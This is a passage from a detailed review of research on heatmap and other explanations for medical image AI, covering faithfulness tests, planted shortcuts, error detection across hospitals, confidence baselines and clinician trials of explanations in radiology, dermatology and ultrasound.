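They also trained the same network design twice from different random starting points and compared the two sets of maps on a scale from 0 (no shared structure) to 1 (identical). For collapsed lungs, the eight methods scored between 0.176 and 0.643, while two networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.976. Two networks can reach the same answer from different cues, so the lower scores do not prove the maps unfaithful. But a doctor used to one version's heatmaps may have to learn to read them again after an update. None of the eight methods passed every test.

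Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a human comparison. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten kinds of finding on X-rays from the Stanford collection, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heatmap methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% worse on average than the second group's, and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% worse, and it tended to grow when findings were small or had complicated shapes. For two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM overlapped better than the second group did.

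Support devices, such as tubes and wires, had one of the highest AUROCs, at 0.969. But the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map landed on the device only 35.7% of the time, because the map's grid is too coarse to trace a thin tube. Grad-CAM may therefore fail to show that a network relies on chest drains, since it located equipment poorly even when the network's task was to find it.

Neither study can show how faithful the maps were to the network. If a network relies on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung, a faithful map marks the drain and scores badly against an outline of the lung, while a map that always marked the lung, whatever the network used, would score well. Draelos and Carin conclude that researchers should never use overlap with an outline to judge whether an explanation is correct. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network or the heatmap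 method causes poor localisation. Arun and colleagues concede that a network may use a chest drain that lies mostly outside the outlined region.

Newer papers report better agreement with experts, but the problem remains. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's overlap with radiologists' outlines averaged 0.72 (1 is a perfect match) across 912 images. Reviewers gave 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5, but they saw only heatmaps for images that the model had classified correctly. They noticed attention to irrelevant marks or objects in 9% of the heatmaps, which might be a more useful finding than the average score.

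### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Testing directly whether an explanation describes its model requires a network with a fault the researchers already know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created such networks for three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They added a hospital tag or a stripe pattern to the training images of one class, or blurred the background. In the bone-age task, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children just before puberty.

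To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the class with the cue. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They then compared explanations of faulty and sound networks both when the tester knew the cue and could examine images containing it, and when the tester didn't know the cue and had only ordinary images.

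The test covered four heatmap methods, but not Grad-CAM. When the tester knew about the tag, the maps for faulty bone-age networks had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blurred background, the similarity was 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps missed this cue even when the tester was looking for it. Sound networks ignored the tag, but their maps for tagged images still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal tag map, so a heatmap that highlights a hospital tag is weak evidence that the network uses it.

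To see whether the maps would alert a tester who did not know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and sound networks on ordinary X-rays. For bone-age networks, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that none of the methods would have alerted the tester, although they describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. But Arun and colleagues found differences of about that size between networks trained on identical data, so a difference does not by itself indicate a fault. A tester with only one network also has no sound version to compare it with.

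The second class of explanation was concept-based. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, which the tester defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the tester supplied them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur. When the tester supplied only the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, the scores for faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

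Explanations of the third class rank the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too, even when the cue was the blur. However, the tester had to choose a test image that contained the cue and notice what it shared with the top-ranked training images. A standard quality measure, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, rose in faulty networks, so a tester who relied on it would have trusted those networks more.

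The same study asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings, with SmoothGrad representing the heatmaps.

| Shown with the prediction | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
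|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty network. Even without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores each lowered the faulty network's rating by a point and did not change the sound network's rating. But that left the faulty network at 3, the middle of the scale, and a network with that rating might well go into use. The participants were not judging medical images, so the experiment does not show how clinicians would have done.

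### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than this study suggests. They first showed a weakness in the study's similarity measures by inventing two heatmap methods, one perfect and one that produced pure noise, and comparing the maps from each with the ideal. The perfect method scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. This criticism counts against the similarity figures above, but not the ratings people gave.

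Their own measure replaces the human tester with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple computer-generated pictures of shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then judged from an explanation whether a network it had not seen was faulty. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With heatmaps, the classifier's accuracy was 98.7% to 100% on one set of pictures, depending on the cue, and 72% to 83% on the other. Concept-based explanations were less informative, giving 57% to 74% across both sets.

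The classifier often succeeded even with pictures from an unrelated class that did not contain the cue, where the heatmaps showed no obvious sign of a fault. So a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's explanations. But although nobody had described the shortcut to the classifier, it had learned from 70 networks with exactly the same one, and a hospital can produce such networks only if it already suspects the cue. The result is a reason to look for better ways of reading explanations, but it does not overturn the finding about human testers.

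### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

At each position, Grad-CAM adds up the contributions of all the learned patterns and keeps only the total. A heatmap can therefore show faults that involve location, but not which patterns contributed. In the worked example, one pattern gave the top-left cell its heat of 4, but two patterns contributing 3 and 1 would have produced the same colour. The colour would also be the same whether the pattern responded to a chest drain or to the edge of a collapsed lung.

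A heatmap can therefore expose a shortcut that is in a different part of the image from the disease, such as a marker in the corner, an arrow or a hospital tag. This works only if the map is faithful to the model and detailed enough to show the object, and if someone knows that nothing in that location should affect the model's output.

A heat map looks right if the model relies on a shortcut that lies in the same place as the disease, as a chest drain can. It also looks right if the model relies on blur, contrast or a scanner's image processing, because these alter how the lung looks without moving the heat away from it. A map cannot usefully locate a cue that is present nearly everywhere, as the attempts to explain the detection of race showed. Missed disease is also hard to explain with a map, because the map leaves out whatever counted against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues offer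 a variant that reverses the sign to show those regions, but it too gives only their location. Finding out what mattered about a region takes an experiment, such as editing the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

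## Whether a heatmap can warn that a particular prediction is wrong

A radiologist reading one patient's X-ray has no time to edit the image and rerun the model, but a warning that the model's answer for this patient is probably wrong would help. Researchers call this failure detection. It requires a score that is available before anyone knows the true diagnosis and that ranks wrong predictions below right ones. The failure-detection AUROC is the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so a score with an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance at telling them apart.

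A heatmap can warn that a prediction is wrong only if the maps of wrong predictions tend to look worse than those of correct ones. Hospitals have few other warnings. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* notes that many radiology tools run with little monitoring, which leaves clinicians to judge for themselves which outputs to trust. The hardest errors to catch are silent failures, which are wrong predictions made with high confidence.

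### A test at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps can warn that a prediction is wrong. They used the NIH collection of chest X-rays to train a convolutional network, the usual design for medical images, and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then ran both models on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per model. A model flagged a finding when its score for that finding passed a threshold chosen on NIH images. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

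The team reduced each heatmap to a single number, its anatomical enrichment. Software outlined the region of the chest that contains the lungs and heart, and then

enrichment = share of the heat inside the region ÷ share of the image that the region covers

If the region covers half the image and holds 80% of the heat, the enrichment is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. Evenly spread heat gives 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. In a more tightly framed image, where the region covers 64% of the area, the same 80% of the heat gives only 1.25.

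The team compared enrichment with the decision margin, which is the distance between the model's score and the threshold. The table gives the failure-detection AUROC for the convolutional network's flags. For the last row, the team combined the margin with a check on whether the model gave the same answer for the mirror image, fitted the combination on NIH patients, and measured what enrichment added to it.

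| | NIH (training hospital) | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Decision margin alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, enrichment had an AUROC of 0.524 at the NIH, compared with 0.660 for the margin, and at most 0.536 at the other sites. Adding enrichment to the combination never raised the AUROC by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

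In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's 1,160 flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered that to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the largest margins lowered it to 42.1%. The margin is still a modest warning, since selecting by it left about 244 false flags among 580 and discarded about 168 correct ones. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

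Among flags, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin, even though the heat in this network's uncut map adds up to the score. Enrichment therefore added information about where the evidence lay, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was correct. A confident false flag arises from strong apparent evidence of a disease, and this evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does when the disease is real. The median enrichment of the convolutional network's flags was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. Fewer than 3% of its flags fell below 1, so a doctor who relied on heat outside the chest as a warning would hardly ever get one.

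### Why the relation reversed

Adding enrichment made the combination perform worse in Hanoi because enrichment's relation to correctness had reversed. At the NIH, among flags that were otherwise alike, those with more concentrated heat were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted combination gave them lower scores, but in Hanoi they were more often right. The relation shifted the same way for LIME and SHAP maps of the same network, so Grad-CAM alone cannot be responsible. When the team refitted the combination on Hanoi cases, enrichment received a positive weight but still brought no clear improvement.

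The reversal probably comes largely from the mix of findings at each hospital. Suppose the maps for enlarged hearts are concentrated and the maps for lung lesions are diffuse. If most heart flags are right and most lesion flags are wrong, high enrichment will go with correct flags, even if enrichment is no higher for right heart flags than for wrong ones. At a hospital where the lesion flags are more accurate, high enrichment will go with wrong flags. Consistent with this account, the convolutional network's median AUROC for enrichment within single findings was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, where 0.5 is chance. A separate rule for each finding might therefore avoid the reversal, but it would barely separate right flags from wrong ones.

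Differences in labelling may also have contributed. The NIH labels come from software that reads radiology reports, while radiologists labelled the images from the other two sites. Some apparent false flags in the NIH data are probably real findings that the software missed.

### Missed findings

A warning that a positive prediction may be wrong doesn't help patients whose disease the model misses. The convolutional network detected edema, or fluid in the lungs, in only one of the 121 Stanford X-rays that showed it, compared with a sensitivity of 42.4% at the NIH. It still ranked the Stanford images fairly well for edema, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the main problem was a threshold that did not suit the new hospital.

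The heatmaps did contain some useful information about missed findings. When the convolutional network missed a finding, its heat was typically more concentrated than when it correctly flagged nothing, which suggests that the evidence fell just short of the threshold. With the combination fitted at the NIH, adding enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by less than 0.01. After refitting on local cases, the gain at Stanford was 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer, and the gain in Hanoi was 0.024 for the convolutional network. But refitting requires local cases with known diagnoses, and Chapagai and colleagues argue that a hospital would do better to use those cases to reset its thresholds and confidence scores.

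### What one number leaves out

No clinicians took part in the three-site study. A radiologist can see the shape of the heat and the anatomy under it, but enrichment measures only how much of the heat falls within the chest, so heat on a tumour counts the same as heat on a healthy rib or a chest drain. Other measures might give better warning of errors, such as the disagreement between explanation methods, which was large. The team trained both models for the study, so commercial products may behave differently.

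A smaller study suggests that looking at the maps directly would not necessarily help. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained networks on Stanford's X-rays and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. One network made 18 confident and correct detections of a collapsed lung, and in 15 of them the heat lay on the upper right lung. It also raised eight confident false alarms, and the researchers could not tell their maps from those of the correct detections by eye. The comparison was informal and the false alarms were very few, but the maps taken together suggested that the network was matching a location instead of recognising the disease. A single map would not reveal this, because it would show only heat in a believable place.

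### Confidence as the score to beat

The model's own confidence is the natural baseline because it requires no extra computation. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses the same baseline for scores that measure how stable a prediction is when the input changes slightly. Methods designed for failure detection often do no better than this baseline. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets and found that none of the advanced scores consistently beat the model's own confidence, even without a change of hospital between training and testing.

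In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested confidence scores under changes of site, image quality and disease subtype. They discarded the least confident predictions one by one and averaged the error rate among those that remained. For chest X-rays, the average was 15.3% on familiar data and 23.1% at new sites. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. It lowered the averages only to 14.9% and 22.1%. No score in the comparison reliably prevented silent failures.

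Newer results with Monte Carlo dropout are mixed. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, report that adding it to confidence raised the failure-detection AUROC from 0.74 to 0.77 on chest X-rays, but only at the institution that supplied the training data. They also passed the result to an AI agent, which could either commit to a diagnosis or ask for further checks. On the less reliable findings, the agent committed to a wrong diagnosis 8.5% of the time when it received the raw numbers and 2.7% when it received a yes-or-no warning. The form of a warning evidently matters as well as its content, though doctors might respond differently.

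In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a paper on detecting coughs from sound, Monte Carlo dropout assigned lower uncertainty to wrong predictions than to right ones. Keeping only the half of the predictions with the least uncertainty reduced accuracy by 17.8 percentage points. Monte Carlo dropout measures uncertainty by how much predictions vary between runs, and this network made the same mistakes on every run.

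### What survives a change of hospital

Calibration is different from failure detection. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, but a model that gives everyone a 10% risk can be perfectly calibrated in a population where 10% are ill without distinguishing who is ill. Calibration also may not transfer to a new hospital. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their networks with temperature scaling, which divides the raw score by a constant, chosen here on familiar images from Stanford. The networks had been underconfident on those images, so the constants were below 1 and raised confidence. A constant of 0.8, for example, turns a probability of 88% into 92%. On the other hospital system's images, this made the networks more confident in their wrong predictions in all four comparisons.

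Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee that a chosen share of the sets, say 90%, will contain the truth. The guarantee depends on new patients resembling those used to calibrate the method. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that when kidney-disease models were applied to a new population, sets with a 90% target contained the truth for only 22% to 25% of patients. The paper recommends watching for such a drop as a sign that a model is unreliable for the patients it is being used on. This is sensible, but a hospital can measure the drop only after it learns the patients' true outcomes.

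An average over many hospitals can also hide the problem. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) shows this with predictions of death in intensive care, using records from 82 hospitals. If the prediction sets contain the truth for 85% of patients at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is 90%.

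Disagreement between separately trained models can at least stop a system from acting when conditions change. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combined five networks and sent uncertain images to a radiologist. On a second dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.787, and the share of images sent for review rose from 31% to 84%. Sending more images for review was appropriate, but it meant the system saved the radiologist little work.

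The same idea works for a commercial product whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) had five models check an FDA-cleared detector of bleeding in the brain on 2,919 stored scans. The detector was right in 1,479 of 1,617 cases (91%) when all five models agreed with it, and in 848 of 1,302 (65%) when at least one disagreed. The check missed 138 errors because all five models made the same mistake as the detector, mostly on very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding.

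Signals from inside a network might add to this, but they can also trigger alarms about changes that make no difference. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, monitored the internal representations of two chest X-ray networks for shifts across whole batches of images. The monitor detected 97% of the image changes they tested, but it also raised an alarm in all six trials in which they altered the representation without changing any output. Heatmaps have a similar limitation. In the three-site study, enrichment for a given finding often shifted between hospitals, but the direction of the shift varied and did not show whether the predictions had become less reliable.

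*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its method measures how typical an image's internal features are of the class the network chose, focusing on variation that the confidence score does not reflect. Adding this measure to confidence matched or improved failure detection in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data, a more consistent record than other scores had in the medical comparisons. Probes that decide when a language model should abstain also look for signs of error in internal activations. But Shin and Kim used general photographs, and their method would still need to beat confidence alone on medical images from a new hospital.

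## Whether explanations make clinicians more accurate

Numerical scores derived from heatmaps were poor warnings of error, but a doctor may get more from an explanation than a score captures. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether explanations make them more accurate.

Studies often merge the effect of the AI's prediction with that of the explanation added to it, and either may also raise a clinician's confidence or trust without any change in accuracy. Measuring both effects on accuracy takes three conditions: clinicians alone, clinicians with predictions, and clinicians with both predictions and explanations. Then

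effect of the advice = accuracy with predictions − accuracy alone

effect of the explanation = accuracy with both − accuracy with predictions

In a trial by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports that their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The predictions accounted for 5.2 of the six percentage points gained, and the 0.8 points added by the heatmaps were not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would not separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the predictions.

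The choice of comparison matters just as much outside medicine. Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for all kinds of images. Heatmaps sometimes improved performance, but they often had no effect or even reduced it, and the results depended heavily on what the heatmaps were compared with. An earlier review that Müller cites, which covered various kinds of explanation, found that people did better with AI plus explanations than with no AI, but no better than with AI alone.

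### Why the overall tally looks better than the trials

Ud Din and colleagues collected 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. Thirty-four of the studies explicitly measured how the explanations affected decisions or diagnostic accuracy. The reviewers classed the effect as positive in 23, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one.

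The neurosurgeons' trial is one of the 23 positive results, even though its heatmaps added no significant benefit. The review accepted either no AI or unexplained AI as a baseline, so a study could count in favour of explanations even if the whole gain came from the AI's predictions. The tally also ignores effect size, so a gain of two points counts as much as a gain of twenty.

Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians and a minimum of one. The reviewers rated eight studies at low risk of bias and 31 at high risk, partly because they rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. Small studies give erratic results, and those with favourable results are probably more likely to be published.

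The low-risk studies are less encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer received either a simple form of AI support or versions that added confidence scores and maps of the tumour's location. Their accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for COVID-19 X-rays during live care and did not change their diagnoses. That result is weak evidence about heatmaps in particular, because the predictions evidently had no effect either.

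*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) included only studies with at least 30 participants. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations affected performance, five found a benefit, six found no effect and two found harm. This count is a better guide than the larger tally because it excludes the smallest studies, although it still only counts results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher proportion, with 38 of 53 studies reporting that explanations helped. But that count combines diagnostic accuracy with how easily clinicians could interpret the system, and it includes confidence scores as well as explanations.

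### Ten clinicians estimating fetal age

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head, taken between 13 and 42 weeks of pregnancy. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with both its estimates and its explanations, with at least a day between rounds. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here they had to judge age by eye, which they are not trained to do.

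The model compared parts of each new image with parts of its training images, called prototypes, and used the similarities to choose an age range spanning about two weeks. Its explanations showed the matching parts with heatmaps and boxes. The four prototypes shown accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, so if the explanations failed to help clinicians, it is unlikely to be because they misrepresented that reasoning.

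The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's predictions, and 14.3 days when they also saw the explanations. The improvement from the predictions was statistically significant, but the further improvement from the explanations was not (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so even with both, the clinicians as a group would have done better by copying its estimates.

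Adding explanations reduced the error of six clinicians and increased the error of four. Three of the six improved by about six or seven days, and two of the four got worse by more than four days. The ten individual changes give a 95% confidence interval from an average 4.5-day reduction in error to an average 1.7-day increase, so the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

The clinicians' comments suggest how the explanations affected accuracy. One clinician, whose error fell by 7.1 days, wrote that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust and understanding. Their estimates were within the model's range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% with them. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. That clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their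 error rose by 4.4 days. Since the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, explanations could reduce errors simply by making clinicians more willing to follow it, and could increase errors by putting them off.

A more useful explanation would help clinicians follow the model selectively. Nicolson and colleagues counted a response as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own first estimate, or did not when it was worse. The share of appropriate responses was 65.8% with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, which is not a significant difference. The researchers also calculated the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the model's estimate that a clinician moves. A clinician who first estimates 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26 and settles on 27.4 has moved 2.6 of the 4 weeks, a weight of 0.65. The average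 was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with explanations, a difference that was also not significant.

Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). But they gave that rating after the last stage, so a hospital could not have used it to decide whom to show the explanations. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. Some of the differences between clinicians may also be ordinary variation between two attempts at a hard task. A group that repeated the second stage without explanations would have shown how large that variation was.

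### Melanoma explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Clinicians in these trials had to work out for themselves which features of the area highlighted by a heatmap or prototype the model had used. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model designed to identify those features for them. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of moles and melanomas with recognised signs, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion. The model learned to detect these signs and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. Its explanation named the signs and outlined where they were.

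In the first of three phases, clinicians diagnosed images without help, and their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2%. It rose to 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnoses and to 73.2% when they also saw its explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Of 116 clinicians, 52 did better with explanations than with diagnoses alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The third phase also told clinicians how certain the model was, so the explanations may not account for all of the small gain.

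The clearest favourable result in this literature comes from a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, half of them melanomas, first with predictions alone and later with explanations too. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Each image counts for 6.25 points, so the average gain was a little under half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

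| Task | Clinicians in the trial | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too | Last step significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading brain tumours (accuracy) | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | No |
| Estimating fetal age (error) | 10 | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | No |
| Melanoma, 2024 (balanced accuracy) | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Melanoma, 2025 (balanced accuracy) | 76 | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% | Yes |

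Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons why the second melanoma trial succeeded and the first did not. The model was more accurate. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, while those in the first trial also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. And the newer system showed only the explanation it was most confident about, instead of everything it had detected. The last reason is the most interesting, because the breast cancer trial also points to an advantage for less detail. However, chance alone could account for the difference between a gain of 0.9 points and one of 2.8.

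Every trial in the table tested explanations last, after clinicians had gained more practice. In the second melanoma trial, they had also already diagnosed the same images. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, which is probably true, but a second look can help even without a memory of the first. Eye-tracking showed that the dermatologists' gaze settled on more points when explanations were on the screen. When they agreed with the model, the average was 16.7 points per image with explanations and 14.2 without. Closer inspection would be a real benefit, but a simple reminder to look carefully might produce it too. Randomising the order, or giving one group the predictions twice, would separate these possibilities.

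In each of the three trials that measured both, the explanations improved clinicians' accuracy less than a fifth as much as the predictions did, even if we take the measured effects at face value.

### Marking the finding on the image

Explanations that point to an abnormality have a more obvious way to help, since a doctor who has overlooked a small fracture may recognise it once it is marked. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 physicians read chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, either with or without marks on the image. Because all of them received the advice, the comparison isolates the effect of the marks. Marks improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.66% (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not significant.

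Those physicians receive less training in reading X-rays than radiologists do, so they would plausibly gain more from being shown where to look. With marks, they performed about as well as the radiologists. But the study's statistical model did not test whether the marks helped one group more than the other, and a significant result in only one group does not establish that difference. On the hardest of the six cases in the analysis, the marks seemed to help radiologists considerably too. The benefit may therefore depend on whether a doctor finds the case hard.

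All the advice in this experiment was correct, so anything that made physicians more willing to accept it would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they had checked the marked area. The experiment supports using marks when the advice is right, as it usually is with a good model, but it doesn't measure the net effect in practice, where some advice is wrong.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that the type of explanation is part of why trials disagree. They report that physicians performed better with local explanations, which are about the patient at hand, than with global ones, which are about how the model works in general. This result comes from an experiment in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the abnormality, while others saw a global one, a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray.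 When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones.

All the advice in that experiment came with an explanation, so it is unclear whether the boxes helped or the typical examples hurt. Radiologists also prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, and a heatmap generated by a real model would often be less precise. Physicians shown boxes spent less time considering the advice and tended to accept it sooner, which saves time when the advice is right but is concerning when it is wrong.

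The advantage of boxes also varied with the reader and the model's stated confidence. Non-radiologist physicians did better with boxes only when that confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. Radiologists may not need help with findings the AI reports with high confidence, while less practised readers may not know how to interpret a box attached to a low-confidence diagnosis.

Format appears to matter for written explanations too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 trial in which step-by-step reasoning from a language model led to the most accurate diagnoses.

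### Similar cases and contrasting evidence

Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations by example the most promising kind. They suggest that clinicians have to think actively to compare a patient with other cases, but tend only to glance at a highlighted region. Of the 51 studies they reviewed, 11 used explanations by example and 37 used heatmaps or other scores for parts of the input.

In one of these studies, a system showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and their accuracy rose significantly from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists gaining most. In another, ten clinicians who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis were more accurate than with a standard single prediction, and their trust better matched whether the system was right. Both designs make it easier to disagree with the AI. A doctor who sees that two of five similar patients turned out to be healthy has a reason to hesitate,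 and a list of evidence against the diagnosis provides such reasons directly.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The gain from similar cases was about two points, and the comparison of arguments involved only ten people. The study of examples that the review rated strongest randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. The counterfactual images produced more trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts, and no group received predictions without explanations.

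The fetal-age model's explanations also used examples, and they brought no significant improvement. One sonographer complained that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, in images where the head lay in a different position from the test image. Clinicians are used to comparing whole patients with known outcomes, but they may not be used to comparing fragments of images that a network rates as similar. The review does not include the fetal-age study or either of the melanoma trials.

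Two prostate MRI studies, each with ten radiologists, found heatmaps and related methods unhelpful. A third, with seven, reported that radiologists scored lesions more accurately with an interactive system that gave explanations in clinical concepts. Ud Din and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters. It may, but the studies also differed in design, and seven radiologists are too few to settle the question. The larger melanoma trials also used clinical concepts, and one of them found no significant gain.

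### Differences between clinicians

The trials disagree on whether beginners or experts benefit more from explanations, so a hospital cannot use them to decide which clinicians should see explanations. In the first melanoma trial, clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions through a dermatoscope gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2), and those who rarely used one lost most. In the second, the benefit was unrelated to years of experience. Gaube and colleagues found their significant gain among physicians without specialist training.

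These results may be compatible if different explanations require different knowledge. A mark on an X-ray shows a less practised doctor where to look. A statement that a mole has "pseudopods" at its margin is useful only to someone who knows what pseudopods look like and can check for them. The two melanoma trials also measured experience differently, the first by how regularly clinicians used dermoscopy and the second by their years in the profession.

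### More confidence, with or without more accuracy

Explanations affected clinicians' confidence and trust more consistently than their accuracy. In the first melanoma trial, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, while accuracy barely changed. Clinicians also agreed with the model slightly more often with explanations (79.5%) than without them (77.1%). Greater confidence could still be useful if it spared patients unnecessary tests, but it would have to rise mainly when the diagnosis was correct.

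Clinicians' trust in that trial depended much more on whether they agreed with the model's diagnosis than on whether they shared its reasons. Trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they did not. When they agreed, trust was only slightly higher if the signs the model gave matched those the clinician had picked out earlier (a correlation of 0.087).

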